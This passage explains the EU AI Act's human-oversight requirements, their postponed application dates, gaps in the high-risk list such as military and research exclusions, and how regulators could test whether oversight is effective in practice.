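Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

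The high-risk list leaves out many cases where supervision matters. It includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, so it could cover a learned controller in a commercial reactor, depending on whether a failure would endanger people. It also includes systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services, but not weather forecasting. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover nuclear launch. It also excludes systems built solely for scientific research, and this exclusion probably applies to many fusion experiments.

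The requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act are sound, but a company could formally meet several of them with a training course and a stop button. Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it, and stopping a controller is safe only if the fallback works. A regulator could judge whether oversight is effective by asking for override records, results of exercises without the machine, and the time crews took to find a fault. A weather service outside the Act's scope could publish the same records voluntarily.
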